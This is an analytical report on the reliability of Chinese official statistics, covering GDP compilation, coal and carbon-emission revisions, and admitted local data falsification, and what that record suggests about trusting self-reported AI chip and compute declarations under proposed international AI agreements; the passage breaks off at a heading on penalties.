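# Reliability of Chinese official statistics as a guide to trusting self-reported AI compute data

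## How Chinese statistics are made and what an AI agreement would ask a state to report

Official statistics are the figures that state bodies collect and publish for domestic use. In China, most come from the National Bureau of Statistics (NBS), an agency under the State Council, the country's cabinet. The bureau dates from 1952, and its statistics include gross domestic product (GDP), industrial output and energy use. Ministries survey their own fields, and some government bodies now publish totals for the country's computing power.

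Economists have argued for decades over how far to trust China's economic figures. That question now also matters for AI, because researchers have proposed international agreements to limit advanced AI under which a state might have to give the others a declaration of what AI hardware it holds and how it uses it. China's statistical record may offer a hint of how reliable its declarations would be, though how good a hint depends on how the statistics are produced and what goes wrong with them.

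### From a firm's accounts to a national figure

China has four tiers of administration (national, provincial, municipal and county), with statistical offices at every tier. A firm's figures used to pass from office to office, through five links in all, before reaching the NBS, according to Shine's *China's reforms for statistical accuracy continue*. Mistakes or alterations could enter at each link. In February 2012 the NBS opened an online platform for about 700,000 industrial, service and real estate companies, which produced about 80% of GDP. *Stats go straight to national database* (Chen, 2012) reported that these companies could now send their production, income and spending figures to national or approved provincial data centres without going through local governments.

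Local offices still kept much of the work. *Service Enterprises Online Reporting System of China*, by Sun and Miao, describes the procedure as NBS statisticians saw it in about 2013. County officials first visit a firm to confirm that it is large enough, then enter it in the Business Register; a firm outside the register cannot use the system. The firm fills in an electronic form, and the software rejects a return whose entries contradict one another or break other set rules. The county, municipality, province and NBS all receive the original return at the same moment, then accept it in that order. A county can therefore no longer rewrite a return without leaving a discrepancy for others to find. But it still decides which firms are on the register, and its staff train firms and telephone them when their returns are late.

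Direct reporting covers only firms above a size threshold. In 2013 the threshold was 20 million yuan in yearly revenue for a wholesaler and 2 million for a hotel or restaurant. The bureau relies on sample surveys for smaller firms.

To get from these returns to GDP, the NBS adds records from the tax authority, the finance ministry, the central bank and the securities regulator. It publishes a first estimate about 15 days after each quarter ends, when many of the records do not yet exist, so it extrapolates. The method appears in an annex to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Preliminary Accounting Results of GDP for the Second Quarter*, which covers the first half of 2026. For many sectors the calculation comes down to

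value added this quarter = value added in the same quarter last year × (1 + growth rate),

where the bureau infers the growth rate from some related indicator that it already has. This has a consequence that is easy to miss. If last year's level left out a tenth of a sector, this year's level leaves it out too, however honest the growth rate.

Corrections based on later records are small. In the most recent one, reported in Xinhua's *China revises 2024 GDP data* (2025), the bureau cut 2024 GDP by 101.8 billion yuan, less than a tenth of one percent, and left growth at 5%. The larger corrections come from the economic census, a count of all businesses outside agriculture that the state carries out every five years.

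The latest economic census used more than 2.1 million enumerators. They counted 33.27 million legal entities at the end of 2023, 52.7% more than in 2018, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *The Fifth National Economic Census Achieved Major Outcomes* (2024). The bureau puts the error rate at 4.7 per thousand, based on a check that the census authorities ran themselves. After the census, the National Bureau of Statistics of China (2024) raised GDP for 2023 by 2.7%. Of that, 1.6 points came from the census and 1.1 from a new way of valuing urban housing services. The figure for services rose by about 4.1 trillion yuan, while industry and construction fell by about 0.7 trillion. The previous two censuses raised GDP by 2.1% for 2018 and 3.4% for 2013, according to Gulf Today's *China revises 2023 GDP by 2.7%, sees little impact on 2024 growth* (2024). In 2015 the bureau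 also raised its past figures for coal use.

### National totals, provincial totals and the motive to inflate

For more than thirty years from 1985, the NBS calculated China's national GDP while each province calculated its own, and the provincial figures often added up to more than the national total. The bureau attributed the gap to differences in accounting method, according to Xinhua's *China to promote unified regional calculation of GDP* (2020). That may explain part of the gap, since a company with plants in two provinces can easily be counted twice.

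Another explanation is deliberate inflation. Local governments have strong incentives to inflate their figures for political promotion, according to the South China Morning Post's *China to unify regional economic data calculation from early 2020*. If a provincial leader's superiors set a growth target and judge him partly on whether he meets it, and his own administration measures growth, he gains by overstating it a little. The county head below him also gains, as does the factory manager who wants to stay on good terms with the county head, so the inflation requires no coordination. Article 7 of the *Statistics Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024) prohibits leading local officials from altering lawfully collected data or having anyone fabricate them, which suggests that the drafters were worried about these officials in particular.

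The NBS announced in 2017 that it would supervise provincial calculations, a change that Caixin Global's *National Bureau of Statistics to Add Oversight on Local Math* (2017) described as a way to eliminate the discrepancies. Unified accounting began with the figures for 2019 and probably made provincial GDP more accurate. But because one office now produces both the provincial and national figures by the same method, a mismatch between them can no longer warn of bad data, and their agreement is weak evidence that the underlying returns are sound.

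The central government also has targets. The same South China Morning Post article reports that analysts were asking whether officials would adjust a census so that official figures would show the economy doubling between 2010 and 2020, a Communist Party goal.

### Four faults behind the word "unreliable"

The claim that Chinese statistics are unreliable can refer to poor measurement, falsification by firms or local officials, deception by the central government, or withholding of data. These problems differ in who knows the truth and, to some extent, in the evidence they leave.

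When measurement is poor, nobody knows the true figure, including the statisticians trying to find it. Ning Jizhe, then head of the NBS, told a statistical congress in 2019 that the country's size, uneven development and mobile population made its statistics hard to compile. Better counts should move some components up and others down, as in 2023, and breaks should appear in the years when definitions changed. *Chinese Statistics* (Holz 2013), an economist's guide to the sources, lists many such breaks. The bureau changed its classification of economic sectors four times between the early 1980s and 2011. In 2011 it also raised the revenue threshold for regular reporting by industrial firms from 5 million yuan to 20 million. The output of state-owned industry in 1999 was 2.2, 2.6 or 3.6 trillion yuan, depending on the official definition of state ownership. A researcher who spliced those series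 together would find large errors that did not come from falsification.

When firms or local officials falsify data, someone below the centre knows the true number and reports a different one. Signs of this would be local figures that add up to more than the national total, values that cluster just above a target, or reported output that is too high for the same place's electricity and tax records. The gap between true and reported figures should also be wider where officials have more to gain from misreporting. The central government is deceived too, but its own total may still be roughly right if the NBS discounts the figures it receives.

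Deception by the central government would be harder to detect from the statistics alone, because the people who control the total can adjust its parts to match. Analysts would look for growth that is too smooth or too reliably on target, and compare reported growth with data the government does not compile, such as night-time light in satellite images or other countries' trade records.

Withholding data leaves a gap, such as a series that stops or a category that stays empty. Holz noticed that the 1994 sector list included weapons and ammunition manufacturing but gave no data for it, and that the entry was gone from the 2002 list. In 1995 the published sectors fell short of the industrial total by about 3% of employment and 2% of gross output, a remainder that he thought might be military industry. He could measure the gap only because the bureau had published a total that still included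 the missing part. If the bureau had also removed that part from the total, the figures would have shown no gap, and the withholding would have bordered on deception.

### What "computing power" counts

An AI chip is a processor that carries out many simple multiplications and additions at once. Developers link thousands of these chips in a data centre to train a model, which means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. A training run is one continuous computation of this kind.

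The usual measure of a chip's speed is the number of floating-point operations (arithmetic steps on decimal numbers) it can do per second. A teraflops (TFLOPS) is 10^12 operations per second and an exaflops (EFLOPS) is 10^18. These figures are normally peak speeds, which real work does not reach. They also depend on the number format. FP32 stores each number in 32 bits and FP16 in 16. FP16 is less precise, but it is precise enough for AI training, and AI chips run much faster in it. If a chip reaches 1,000 TFLOPS in FP16 and 100 in FP32, the same 10,000 chips total 10 EFLOPS in FP16 and 1 EFLOPS in FP32.

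China officially calls the total peak speed of AI processors "intelligent computing power". Analysts abroad often prefer to measure a mixed stock of processors in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed.

A training run can be measured by the total number of operations it performs (FLOP), as distinct from operations per second (FLOP/s). The total is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, the share of that speed achieved, and the duration. If the 10,000 hypothetical chips work in FP16 at 40% of peak speed for 30 days, they perform about 10^25 operations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that puts the most powerful systems in 2024 at roughly that scale.

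China's National Data Administration (NDA) collects compute figures through an annual survey. The survey's rules, 国家数据局's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025) (roughly, "national data resources statistical survey system"), look much like those for GDP. Most firms fill in an online form by the end of February. Provincial data offices review the returns and pass them to the NDA, while the head offices of centrally owned groups add up their subsidiaries' figures and report directly. The offices that compile the totals compare each figure with earlier ones and query large jumps.

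The respondent has a legal duty to answer truthfully and completely, but it is less clear what a truthful answer would be. Even if every respondent were scrupulous, the total would be hard to interpret. The forms that cover computing power combine GPUs (the type of processor behind most AI work) and ordinary processors in TFLOPS, and don't specify a number format. They also have a line for the share of "intelligent computing servers". Centrally owned groups calculate this share from the number of servers, whereas banks and data-service companies calculate it from storage space, which has little to do with AI capacity. Large firms in other industries are included in the survey if they have built their own computing centre, data centre or private cloud, but their form has no line for computing power.

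### What a state would declare

Wasil and colleagues expect an agreement to restrict data centres and training runs, for instance by capping the number of operations in any one run. To show that it was complying, a state might declare three kinds of information.

The most tangible of the three is a chip inventory, which lists AI chips by type, number and location, and in stricter schemes by serial number. An inspector could in principle check each entry by looking at the chip. Energy use is a coarser measure. The electricity that reaches a data centre limits how much computing it can do, but Wasil and colleagues caution that converting energy use into operations may reveal only large violations. Training runs are the least tangible, because the chips that performed a run look the same afterwards as chips that spent the month answering customers' questions.

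A government could not simply copy these declarations from its statistical returns. Article 28 of the Statistics Law, which the NDA reprints at the head of its rules, bars anyone from passing on survey data that identify a respondent or using them for anything but statistics. A site-by-site chip list would therefore appear to need its own legal basis and forms, though the same companies and provincial offices might well fill in those forms.

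A declaration is correct if what it lists is accurate, and complete if it lists everything it should. If a state declares 20 data centres and inspectors find every chip at all 20 exactly as described, the declaration is correct. It is still incomplete if the state has a twenty-first data centre. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the declared sites, but however carefully they check those sites, someone also has to search elsewhere to test completeness.

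In China's statistical system, software checks firms' returns for correctness, and the economic census mainly checks for completeness. After the 2004 census, the NBS raised its count of regularly reporting industrial firms for that year by 26%, from 219,463 to 276,474, but raised their gross output by only 7.7%. Holz infers that most of the newly captured firms were small. Such omissions are tolerable in economic statistics because they tend to be minor, but under an AI agreement a state could leave out its largest data centre because of its size.

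The same percentage error also matters more in a chip inventory than in GDP. A 3% error in GDP, about the size of the census revisions, changes little for most users. If a state with a million AI chips left 3% of them off its inventory, 30,000 chips would go unreported, three times the number in the example cluster above.

The motives may even be opposite. An official whose superiors reward growth will tend to report too much, but a state under a ceiling on chips or training runs would gain by reporting too little. Wasil and colleagues assume throughout that one party is actively trying to hide something from the others. A domestic statistic can be badly wrong without such an adversary, because a county padded its output or a form left out a number format. What, if anything, we can infer about a declaration from that error depends on which of the four faults produced it, and on whether that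 fault would recur when a state reports to a rival government and benefits from a smaller number.

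## Official revisions of coal use and carbon emissions

Growth targets reward Chinese officials for reporting large numbers, but the incentive with coal has often been to underreport. Since the late 1990s the central government has ordered small mines to close, capped coal output and set targets for using less energy per unit of GDP. Each of these policies gave somebody a reason to report less coal than they had dug or burned. The coal figures are therefore probably the closest parallel in China's official statistics to what a state would report under a ceiling on AI chips. The NBS has had to revise them several times, almost always upward.

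### The revision of 2015

The third economic census, which collected data for 2013, found far more coal use than the NBS had been reporting. The bureau released the higher figures gradually. It first referred to them in February 2015, when it published the census, according to Carbon Pulse's *China's coal use up to 17% higher than reported* (2015). In May, some of the new data appeared "without fanfare" in the *China Statistical Abstract*, a yearly digest, according to Mathews and Tan's *The Revision of China's Energy and Coal Consumption Data* (2015). The Abstract raised the coal use figures for the years since 2000 but gave them only in energy units and offered no specific reason for the change. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) had to estimate the tonnages itself in *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015). The full figures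 followed in an energy yearbook in August. The *New York Times* reported them on its front page on 3 November, the same month the Paris climate conference was due to open.

The bureau revised its figure for raw coal consumption in 2012 from 3.5 billion tonnes to 4.1 billion. The increase of 600 million tonnes, or 17%, was over 70% of what the United States burned in a year, according to AFP's *China raises coal use figures by billions of tonnes* (2015). By energy content, the EIA put the increase at up to 14% for consumption and up to 7% for production. The oil and gas revisions were much smaller, at most 1.7% for petroleum and 3.4% for natural gas, according to Korsbakken, Peters and Andrew in *Uncertainties around reductions in China's coal use and CO2 emissions*. The same census also changed GDP far less, so coal was an unusually bad case compared with these other statistics.

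The percentages for tonnage and energy differ because the energy in a tonne of coal varies. Coal contains ash, which adds weight but no heat. To compare different coals, statisticians convert them to tonnes of coal equivalent (tce), each equal to 29.31 gigajoules. Sinton (2001), in *Accuracy and Reliability of China's Energy Statistics*, counts a typical tonne of Chinese raw coal as 0.714 tce. For example, if a census added 600 million tonnes of poorer coal, at 17 gigajoules per tonne, to an old annual figure of 3,500 million tonnes at 21 gigajoules per tonne, tonnage would rise by 600/3,500, or 17%, but energy by only (600 × 17)/(3,500 × 21), or 14%.

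Poor coal can't be the whole explanation, though. In 2015 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, published calculations by the research firm Bloomberg New Energy Finance (BNEF) showing that the revision added 7% by tonnage and 11% by energy over 2000–2012 as a whole. Adding only poor coal would have raised tonnage by a larger percentage than energy. The figures would make sense if the bureau had also raised its estimate of the heat in coal it had already counted.

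According to BNEF, most of the missing coal came from small illegal mines, and most of it went to industries other than power generation. Song Guojun, an environmental economist at Renmin University, told AFP that many users at county level and below had never appeared in the official statistics. Until 2009 the bureau had only estimated energy use below the county level. Mathews and Tan traced more than half of the extra energy use in 2012 to makers of chemicals, iron and steel, and mineral products such as cement. For coal alone, the largest correction was in coal mining and washing (cleaning coal after it leaves the pit), which made up nearly a quarter of the total. Mathews and Tan suspected that many small steel mills and mines had been operating without approval and so were reluctant to file returns.

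Mathews and Tan attribute 11% of the extra coal in 2012 to electricity generation, whereas BNEF found that the revision lowered the power sector's coal use by 6.3% over 2000–2012. The different periods may explain some of the conflict. Even so, outsiders could be more certain of how much coal the bureau had added to its figures than of which sectors had burned it.

### The gap in the coal balance

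Anyone who had read the old figures closely had some warning. Energy statisticians draw up a coal balance each year, which sets the coal available against the coal that users report:

supply = production + imports − exports − additions to stocks

gap = supply − recorded uses

Recorded uses include both coal that plants turn into electricity, heat or coke and coal that final consumers burn. If the data were perfect, the gap between supply and recorded uses would be zero. In practice some coal is unaccounted for, and the statisticians enter it as "statistical error".

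That entry grew from 55 million tonnes in 2009 to 274 million in 2012, David Fridley of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory told NRDC. The 2012 gap equalled 7.8% of reported consumption, according to Korsbakken and colleagues, which implies recorded uses of about 3,510 million tonnes and a supply of about 3,790 million. The gap was larger than the total coal consumption of any other country except the United States and India. A poor estimate of stocks might explain a gap of 55 million tonnes, but a fivefold increase in three years more likely means that mines and ports were recording coal that buyers were not.

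The balance showed the direction of the error but understated its size. The bureau raised consumption for 2012 by about 600 million tonnes, more than twice the gap. Roughly 300 million tonnes must therefore have been missing from the supply side as well, presumably because unrecorded mines had sold it to unrecorded customers. This fits the EIA's finding that the revision also raised production, though by less than consumption. After the revision, the gap for 2013 was only 6 million tonnes, which is a good sign, but a small gap doesn't rule out coal missing from both supply and consumption.

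An analyst could draw up a similar balance for AI chips by comparing domestic production plus imports with declared stocks. This would reveal chips that passed through customs but were not declared in the inventory, though it would miss chips that were both smuggled in and undeclared.

The coal gap also seems to have served as a warning inside China. Fridley said it was one motive for collecting energy data at the lowest local levels during the 2013 census. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which compiles energy data for its member governments, had the same unexplained coal in its own tables. The NBS gave it detailed balances for 2011 to 2013, which resolved the problem, according to the IEA's *Special data release with revisions for the People's Republic of China*. Without relying on the coal balance, the Carnegie Endowment (2013), an American think tank, warned in January 2013 that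 China had no reliable way to collect figures from its many small private mines, and that this cast doubt on any target the government might set for coal.

### Mines that closed only on paper

The small mines had caused a worse failure in the late 1990s. Sinton describes two coal markets in China at that time. Large state mines sold to large, mostly state-owned users, and the NBS could count both fairly well. Tens of thousands of small mines sold to local workshops and households, and the bureau knew little about their output or their customers' use. Small township and village mines produced 18% of China's coal in 1980 and 49% in 1995, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Botched Coal Statistics*.

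The central government began a campaign to shut small mines in 1997 or 1998 (accounts differ), citing safety and the environment, and capped national coal output. It reported that by the end of 2000 it had closed 46,000 of the 74,000 mines operating in 1997. In China Economic Review's *Stoking the coals*, Shi Wanpeng, a vice-minister of the State Economic and Trade Commission, credited the closures with cutting production by 300 million tonnes. Primary energy output, which is mostly coal, fell by 18% in the official figures between 1996 and 1999, while reported economic growth stayed strong.

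Many of the mines had reopened or had never stopped, as even the state-run *China Coal News* reported. According to the Jamestown Foundation's article, local governments wanted the tax revenue, so they ignored the cap and under-reported both the supply and the use of coal in their areas. Sinton writes that official sources either had no estimates of output from nominally closed mines or could not report them. If the NBS had published a figure for those mines, it would have admitted that the closures had failed.

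The coal balance also revealed this, but with the opposite sign. Recorded use exceeded recorded production by 195 million tonnes in 1999 and 175 million in 2000, when the difference had normally been under 50 million. Imports could not have made up the difference, because China exported 99 million tonnes more than it imported over the two years. Stocks could have supplied only about enough to cover those net exports. That left 370 million tonnes of coal that had been recorded as used but not as mined.

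Sinton tested whether the closed mines could account for the gap. If half of the 46,000 had reopened, and each dug the 8,000 tonnes a year typical of a small mine, they would have added about 183 million tonnes a year, which over two years almost exactly equals the gap. He rightly called the calculation "merely hypothetical", since nobody had counted the reopened mines and a different guess would not have matched the gap, but it does show that the explanation is feasible. Chinese specialists cited in the Jamestown Foundation's article reached similar amounts. Liu Xueyi and Liu Anhua of the China Energy Research Association estimated unreported output at 52 million tonnes in 1998, 225 million in 1999 and 260 million in 2000, falling to about 175 million in each of the next two years. Pan Weier, who wrote a yearly review of the industry, put it at about 209 million for 2001. If these estimates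 are roughly right, much of the reduction that the vice-minister claimed occurred only in the statistics.

Part of the reported fall in coal use was probably real. *Trends in China's Energy Consumption* (Sinton and Fridley, 2000) lists other causes, including a shift away from heavy industry and households switching from coal to electricity and gas. Sinton also thought the consumption figures might be close to the truth, because the bureau seemed to be counting much of the illegal coal when it reached users. Production figures are normally more reliable than consumption figures, since a few producers are easier to count than many consumers.

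Coal production was under-reported in 1999, when the government was restricting mines, and consumption was under-reported around 2010, when it was pressing provinces to use less energy. That reversal may be the most useful detail in the episode because it suggests that people under-report whatever current policy restricts, though two cases don't establish a rule. The official list of mines was also incomplete rather than incorrect, since it left out supposedly closed pits that were still working.

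The NBS took years to correct the figures. In February 2006 it raised its figure for total energy use in 2001 from 1,349 to 1,432 million tce, about 6%, and made smaller increases for 2002 to 2004. It gave these changes little publicity. Some of the delay was surely due to a lack of staff. In 2001 fewer than six people at the bureau compiled the national energy statistics, while the EIA had 375 employees, who also had other work.

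### Disputes over carbon emissions

China has often left the calculation of its yearly carbon emissions to others, who start from its coal statistics. In outline,

carbon released = tonnes of coal × energy per tonne × carbon per unit of energy × share that actually burns,

and a tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2). An error in any of these terms passes straight into the result. Researchers have found errors in several of them, and not all in the same direction.

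The first term depends on whose statistics one uses. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories*, calculated emissions for 2010 twice by the same method, once from the national energy figures and once from those of the 30 provinces. The national data gave 7,693 million tonnes of CO2 and the provincial data gave 9,084 million. The difference of about 1.4 billion tonnes was roughly equal to Japan's yearly emissions, and coal accounted for 71% of it. The provinces reported 747 million tonnes more raw coal use than the NBS, mainly in coal washing and manufacturing.

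The bureau attributed the gap to provinces using different factors to convert fuels into standard units. Guan and colleagues answered that the physical tonnages of coal should then agree, but they differed by 24%. They suggested instead that the gap came from poor record-keeping by small firms and political pressure on officials at both levels. A province that exaggerates its GDP must also report more energy use to make the claim plausible, while the national target of a 20% gain in energy efficiency over 2006–2010 gave officials a reason to report less. However, the summed provincial GDP was only about 9% above the national figure, and the provinces' cement and steel output was only 2 to 3% above the national totals, so inflating coal use to match GDP could hardly account for a 24% excess.

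The 2015 revision largely settled this, mostly in the provinces' favour. For 2012, the provincial total was again 24% above the bureau's original national figure of 3.5 billion tonnes, which works out at about 4.35 billion. The revised national figure, 4.1 billion, is much closer to the provincial total than to the original. An outsider who had assumed that provinces exaggerate and the central government corrects them would have chosen the worse number.

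A second dispute concerned how much carbon a tonne of Chinese coal releases. In August 2015 Liu, Guan and colleagues argued in *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production* that existing estimates of China's emissions were too high. They had carbon measurements from 4,243 state-owned mines and, separately, 602 coal samples from the 100 largest mining areas. The samples averaged 27% ash, against 14% for American coal. A tonne therefore held about 21 gigajoules, below the 28.2 that other inventories took from guidelines by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate. Liu and colleagues concluded that the carbon released per tonne of Chinese coal was 40% below the IPCC default. Although they estimated energy use at 10% above the national statistics, their emissions total for 2013 was 14% below that of a leading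 international inventory. Their figure for 2005 was 12% below what China had reported to the United Nations.

Teng and Zhu (2015), in *Which estimation is more accurate?*, disputed most of this. Zhu worked at a research institute of China's planning agency, whose climate department had published the official inventory study, so Zhu was not neutral, but readers can check the objections. The IPCC gives no default for coal in general, only separate values for five types. Liu and colleagues had compared an average for all Chinese coal with 0.713 tonnes of carbon per tonne, which works out as the value for coking coal, the highest of the five. Even if 0.713 is accepted as the default, the 40% figure looks doubtful. Teng and Zhu report the Chinese values as 0.491 to 0.499, which are about 30% below 0.713. The default is a little over 40% above the Chinese values, so the published figure may have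 resulted from dividing the difference by those values instead of by the default.

Teng and Zhu also found that the official inventory for 2005 included sources that Liu and colleagues had left out, such as lime, steelmaking and waste incineration. When both estimates covered the same sources, the difference shrank from 12% to 7.6%, or to 5.6% if both used the same method. Part of the remaining difference came from how each side defined coal. Liu and colleagues used raw coal, while the official inventory used the cleaned coal that mines sell, for which sales records give better data on quality. Both sides could therefore have measured honestly and still disagreed by several percent. Firms that answer China's computing-power survey can likewise mean different things by a TFLOPS.

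The revised energy data then pushed the estimate back up. Korsbakken and colleagues applied Liu and colleagues' values for carbon per unit of energy, which the dispute affected much less, to the bureau's figures from before and after the revision. The revision raised estimated emissions for 2013 by 925 million tonnes of CO2, or 11%, and the total for 2000–2013 by 7.6 billion tonnes. Physics Today's *China burns more coal than previously reported* (2015) pointed out that scientists' estimate of the total CO2 in the air did not change.

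Korsbakken and colleagues mainly studied how far one can trust a year's first figures. In February 2015 the NBS announced that coal consumption had fallen by 2.9% in 2014. The IEA used this to estimate that China's CO2 emissions had dropped by about 1.5%, enough to bring world emissions down slightly. But the 2.9% fall was by weight. Coal use measured by energy had risen by 0.06%, and Korsbakken and colleagues estimated that emissions had grown by 0.8%. According to Eco-Business' *Too early to hail dip in China's CO2, despite coal fall*, they later lowered this to 0.5% and found a fall of 0.1% for 2015, when coal use dropped by 3.7% by weight but 1.5% by energy. One of them, Glen Peters, said the data were too uncertain to tell whether emissions had gone up or down that year.

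They also found that revisions had affected China's growth rates much less than its totals. The bureau raised its coal use figures by 5 to 10% for most years since 2000 after the second economic census, and by 10 to 15% after the third. The revisions changed annual growth rates by an average of only 0.38 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.93, and about a third of the changes were downward. As with GDP, omitting a steady share distorts the level but not the growth rate. This is reassuring for an economist who studies trends, but would be less so for someone checking compliance with a fixed ceiling, because compliance depends on the total.

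### Later revisions, up to 2026

The fourth economic census, for 2018, led the National Bureau of Statistics of China (NBS) to revise its energy data for 2014 to 2017. Guan (2021) notes in *Assessment to China's Recent Emission Pattern Shifts* that considerable inconsistencies remained after this revision. The fifth census also collected data on energy production and consumption, according to the NBS's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 1)*, so the coal data may well be revised again.

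The latest dispute began in early 2026 and is about a definition rather than a count. China aimed to cut its carbon intensity, the amount of CO2 emitted per unit of GDP, by 18% over 2020–2025. Earlier official figures had pointed to a wide miss, but in March 2026 the new five-year plan reported a cut of 17.7%. The likely reason is that the measure now appears to include CO2 from industrial processes as well as from fuel. According to Carbon Brief's *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions*, a footnote to the yearly statistical communiqué described the measure as covering emissions from "energy activities and industrial production".

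The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), the research group behind the analysis, calculated that the new figures imply a 7% rise in emissions over the five years, half the 14% that the earlier ones implied. The difference is about 700 million tonnes of CO2 a year. A 17.7% cut in carbon intensity and a 7% rise in emissions imply that GDP grew by about 30%. With that growth, a 14% rise in emissions would have meant an intensity cut of only about 12%. CREA adds that China has never officially defined how it measures carbon intensity. According to Patel (2026), in *Q&A*, the plan also sets the next target, a 17% cut by 2030, on the changed basis.

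Dialogue Earth's *China's new carbon-intensity measure has not changed its climate pledges* (2026), a reply published in August, argues that other countries will judge China's 2030 pledge by its national inventory and its reports under the climate treaty, which a footnote in a domestic communiqué cannot alter. It also warns against inferring emissions from intensity, since GDP figures change after each census and China does not publish process emissions through the same routine channels as energy emissions. Both points are fair, but the second is partly a complaint about missing data. If the government wanted to end the argument, it could publish its definition and the old series recalculated on the new basis.

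### Concealment or self-correction

After the 2015 revision, Lauri Myllyvirta, then at Greenpeace and later at CREA, described deliberate under-reporting by provinces. In a passage that Carbon Pulse quotes, he wrote that many provinces were failing to meet their energy-intensity targets between 2010 and 2012 and "fudged the numbers to keep the central government happy". Nearly all the revisions were upward, which fits his account. *The consistency of China's energy statistics and its implications for climate policy* found that the old data had overstated China's progress in cutting emissions intensity between 2005 and 2012, which fits it too. Provinces may have under-reported, but that can't explain why the NBS's national figure was even lower than the provinces' published totals.

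Mathews and Tan instead blamed poor quality control at every level of government and took the revision as a sign of openness. Their best evidence is that the bureau also raised its figures for energy from non-fossil sources, such as hydropower, nuclear and wind, by 15 to 22%, a larger correction than the one for coal. A government that wanted to look green would have had little reason to under-report those sources. This is a good argument against a central plan to conceal coal use, but a weaker one against local under-reporting, because a province with a target for total energy use benefits from leaving out energy of any kind.

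The timing is also evidence against a cover-up by China's leaders. In the autumn of 2015, other countries were praising China for promising a carbon market and $3.1 billion for poorer nations. Elizabeth Economy observed in *China Recalculates Its Coal Consumption* that a month later the discussion had shifted to the coal figures. The NBS had published those figures itself, in a year when countries were negotiating a new climate treaty.

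The government could admit to a billion tonnes of extra CO2 a year without breaching its international pledges. Its main pledges were to reach a peak in emissions by around 2030 and to cut emissions per unit of GDP by 60 to 65% from the 2005 level. The bureau had raised its coal-use figures by a similar proportion, 12 to 14%, for every year since 2005, so the revision barely changed the ratio between later emissions and the 2005 level. China had also submitted its pledge several months after the census came out, so its negotiators could have known the new figures.

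China did have a fixed domestic target, which was to keep coal consumption below 4.2 billion tonnes a year by 2020. Under the old statistics it had ample room. The revised figure for 2013 was 4.24 billion tonnes, already over the limit seven years before the deadline, and the NBS published it anyway. This is real evidence that the NBS was willing to report an unwelcome total, though the total was embarrassing only against a domestic target and did not reveal a violation that a rival government could punish.

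The 2015 episode looks like a mixture of poor measurement and local under-reporting that the central government eventually found and corrected. The errors over the closed mines are harder to excuse. The central government had announced a success, and the people best placed to contradict it were profiting from the coal. The public figures stayed wrong for years, although the bureau had reason to suspect the truth from its own coal balance.

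## Admitted falsification, punished officials and withdrawn data

The coal revisions do not show how much of the error was deliberate. In several other cases, Chinese authorities have admitted falsifying data or accused others of doing so. Local governments admitted exaggerating GDP and tax revenue, while power companies, which pay for their carbon emissions, underreported them.

### Liaoning, Inner Mongolia and Binhai

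In 2015, officials in China's industrial northeast said that they had overstated revenue, household income and GDP for several years. According to Fortune (2015), they said the region's figures dropped so sharply that year partly because the new figures no longer included the overstatement.

Liaoning was the first province to formally admit falsifying its data. Its new governor told the provincial legislature about the falsification in January 2017, after national auditors had found that the exaggeration grew every year from 2011 to 2014, according to Caixin Global's *Officials Come Clean About Cooking the Books* (2018). The province had overstated its fiscal revenue by about 20%. The South China Morning Post's *Why Chinese officials are suddenly coming clean over cooking the books* applies the 20% figure to GDP, but other accounts, including a later one in the same newspaper, refer to fiscal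 data.

In January 2018 the governments of Inner Mongolia, the Binhai development zone in the port city of Tianjin, and Baotou, an industrial city in Inner Mongolia, also cut their figures for 2016. Chinascope's *More Fake GDP Numbers Reported in China*, which relays Xinhua, gives the amounts for Inner Mongolia and Binhai. Caixin Global worked out the figure for Baotou from its mayor's report.

| Place | Figure for 2016 | Amount removed (billion yuan) | Share removed |
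|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | Public budget revenue | 53 | 26% |
| Inner Mongolia | Industrial value added | 290 | 40% |
| Binhai | GDP | 335 | 33% |
| Baotou | Fiscal revenue | 14 | 52% |

Binhai cut its 2016 GDP figure by about a third, partly because it had been counting everything that companies registered there produced, even if they produced it elsewhere. The NBS had long required local governments to count only local activity. *Tianjin Economic Zone Cuts 2016 GDP by $102.3 Billion* (Caixin Global, 2018) reports that Binhai attributed the new figure to both the correct method and an effort to "wring out data inflation", but never said how much of the cut came from each. The online post with the explanation disappeared within hours. People who cite Binhai as a place where a third of the economy was invented are therefore going beyond what the zone admitted. Still, its old method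 was not an innocent mistake, since the NBS had forbidden it and it enlarged Binhai's reported GDP by hundreds of billions of yuan.

In September 2018, the NBS named five localities where about 200 firms had filed false returns. Caixin Global's *Five Regions Caught Telling Companies to Cook Their Books* (2018) reports that staff of the local statistics offices told firms what to report and sometimes filled in the forms for them. In Kailu, a county in Inner Mongolia, the authorities offered rewards to companies that reported altered data, and about 35 did. In Binhai, some of the firms had suspended operations. A report to the national legislature that June had found that firms in Lingang, an economic area inside Binhai, inflated some of their data 56 times over.

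These cases show a weakness in the online reporting system, which the NBS introduced in 2012 to stop local offices from rewriting firms' returns unnoticed. If a county official tells a firm's accountant what number to enter, every office receives the same false return and has no discrepancy to find. The reform seems to have shifted some of the falsification to the point where firms enter their data.

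There is also reason for some scepticism about the confessions, because the people who made them could gain from lower figures. Caixin Global reports speculation that local governments were showing weaker revenue to argue for larger transfers from the central government. A new governor who revises down his predecessor's figures also has his own growth measured from a lower base. Caixin Global also offers less cynical explanations: central investigators were forcing the admissions, and Beijing had begun to give growth less weight when judging local leaders.

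The 2018 economic census led to a larger round of cuts. Tianjin lowered its GDP for that year by 29%, Jilin by 25.3% and Heilongjiang by 21.5%, according to Caixin Global's *Nearly Half of Chinese Local Governments Revise 2018 GDP Down* (2020). Officials attributed some of the revisions to the crackdown on falsification and to corrected errors, again without separating the two. Liaoning, which had admitted falsifying data three years earlier, cut its GDP by only 7.1%.

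### Penalties

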